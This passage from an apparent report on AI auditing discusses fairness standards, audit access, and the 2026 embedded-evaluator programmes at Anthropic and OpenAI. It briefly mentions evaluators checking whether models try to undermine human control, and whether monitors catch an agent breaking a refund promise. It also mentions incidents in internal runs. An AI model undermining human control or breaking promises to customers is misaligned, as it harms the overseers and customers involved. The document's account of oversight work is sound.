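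An auditor who has the outcomes also needs a standard to judge them by. The US news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Vadlamani and colleagues recount that ProPublica found the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than it did white defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk of reoffending in each group. Both claims could be true of the same data. An auditor of the refund agent would have to choose whether to compare wrong refusals per genuine claim or per refusal, and should decide this before seeing the results.

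Other cases in Galdon Clavell and Magaard's survey show that an audit's usefulness depends heavily on access and publication. Eticas audited a Latin American government's system for predicting risks to children, which had scored 3.9 million children. It found that the system in practice detected poverty and often scored children who were not in its training data. Eticas delivered its findings in March 2020, but the full report never became public, so families could not use it.

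Amnesty International tried to audit a system in the Indian state of Telangana but couldn't get access. In Buenos Aires, by contrast, a court ordered an examination of a facial recognition system that was supposed to search only for fugitives. The examination showed that the system had been used to search for more than 15,000 people who weren't on the fugitive list.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that audits are rare in these regions mainly because nobody is required to pay for them. They want development banks and charities that fund AI systems to require independent evaluation. Eticas would presumably get some of that work, but their argument is plausible. The United Kingdom has 524 firms selling AI assurance, so a market can develop where customers are willing to pay.

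Researchers are also trying to standardise how auditors work. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a method with four parts: a chart of responsibilities, interview questions, a rubric for scoring the system and a template for the final report. The researchers tried it on a document-tagging tool at a large company and a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, and interviewed six experts. They found problems specific to each system and report early evidence that auditors could use the method in different organisations.

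These are small tests, and the researchers ran both trials of the method themselves. They use "outcomes" mainly to mean the data, models and test results that a development process produces. For the housing tool, that wouldn't necessarily include whether a rejected family found somewhere to live, although the method provides for interviews with affected communities. The researchers assume that better processes lead to better systems, and acknowledge that proving it would take long-term studies.

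### Arrangements in December 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. The leaders of several AI companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which committed them to independent external auditors or evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that this oversight is voluntary.

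Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first METR team on 15 October. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks.

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and how it manages them | Six staff; Anthropic can't veto publication |
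| Accenture at Anthropic | How Anthropic builds and deploys models | Anthropic pays |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control | Six staff for four months; Apollo may explain the limits of its access |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no payment |
| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Two separate assessments |
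| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will publish findings |

Outside investigators have different rights to publish. At Anthropic, METR has to accept redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and can say publicly if it thinks they go too far, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Transluce, a non-profit research group, can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version of the results. All five of the 2026 incidents discussed earlier took place in internal runs, so the public may not hear about some of the most relevant results.

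Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of its work as essential. Transluce will likewise disclose which access requests OpenAI refused. These disclosures help readers tell whether an evaluator found no problem or was unable to look for one.

Critics say OpenAI has offered less than it promised. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, an AI safety research group, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but argues that the programme falls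 short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge. Transluce itself describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

Paying evaluators can also create a conflict of interest. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, yet Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies were already business partners. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Evaluators who aren't paid by developers avoid that conflict, but they need donors, and few non-profits could afford to station six people at every developer.

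Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners have legal powers, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. California lawmakers have proposed a larger role for the state. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, and SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI systems. Both bills address auditors' competence and independence more than the lack of recorded outcomes.

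Even the broadest of these arrangements, METR's access at Anthropic, excludes customer data, for understandable privacy reasons. An embedded evaluator could test whether a monitor would catch a broken promise to pay a refund, but couldn't read the retailer's transcripts, let alone ask its customers whether their kettles were cracked.
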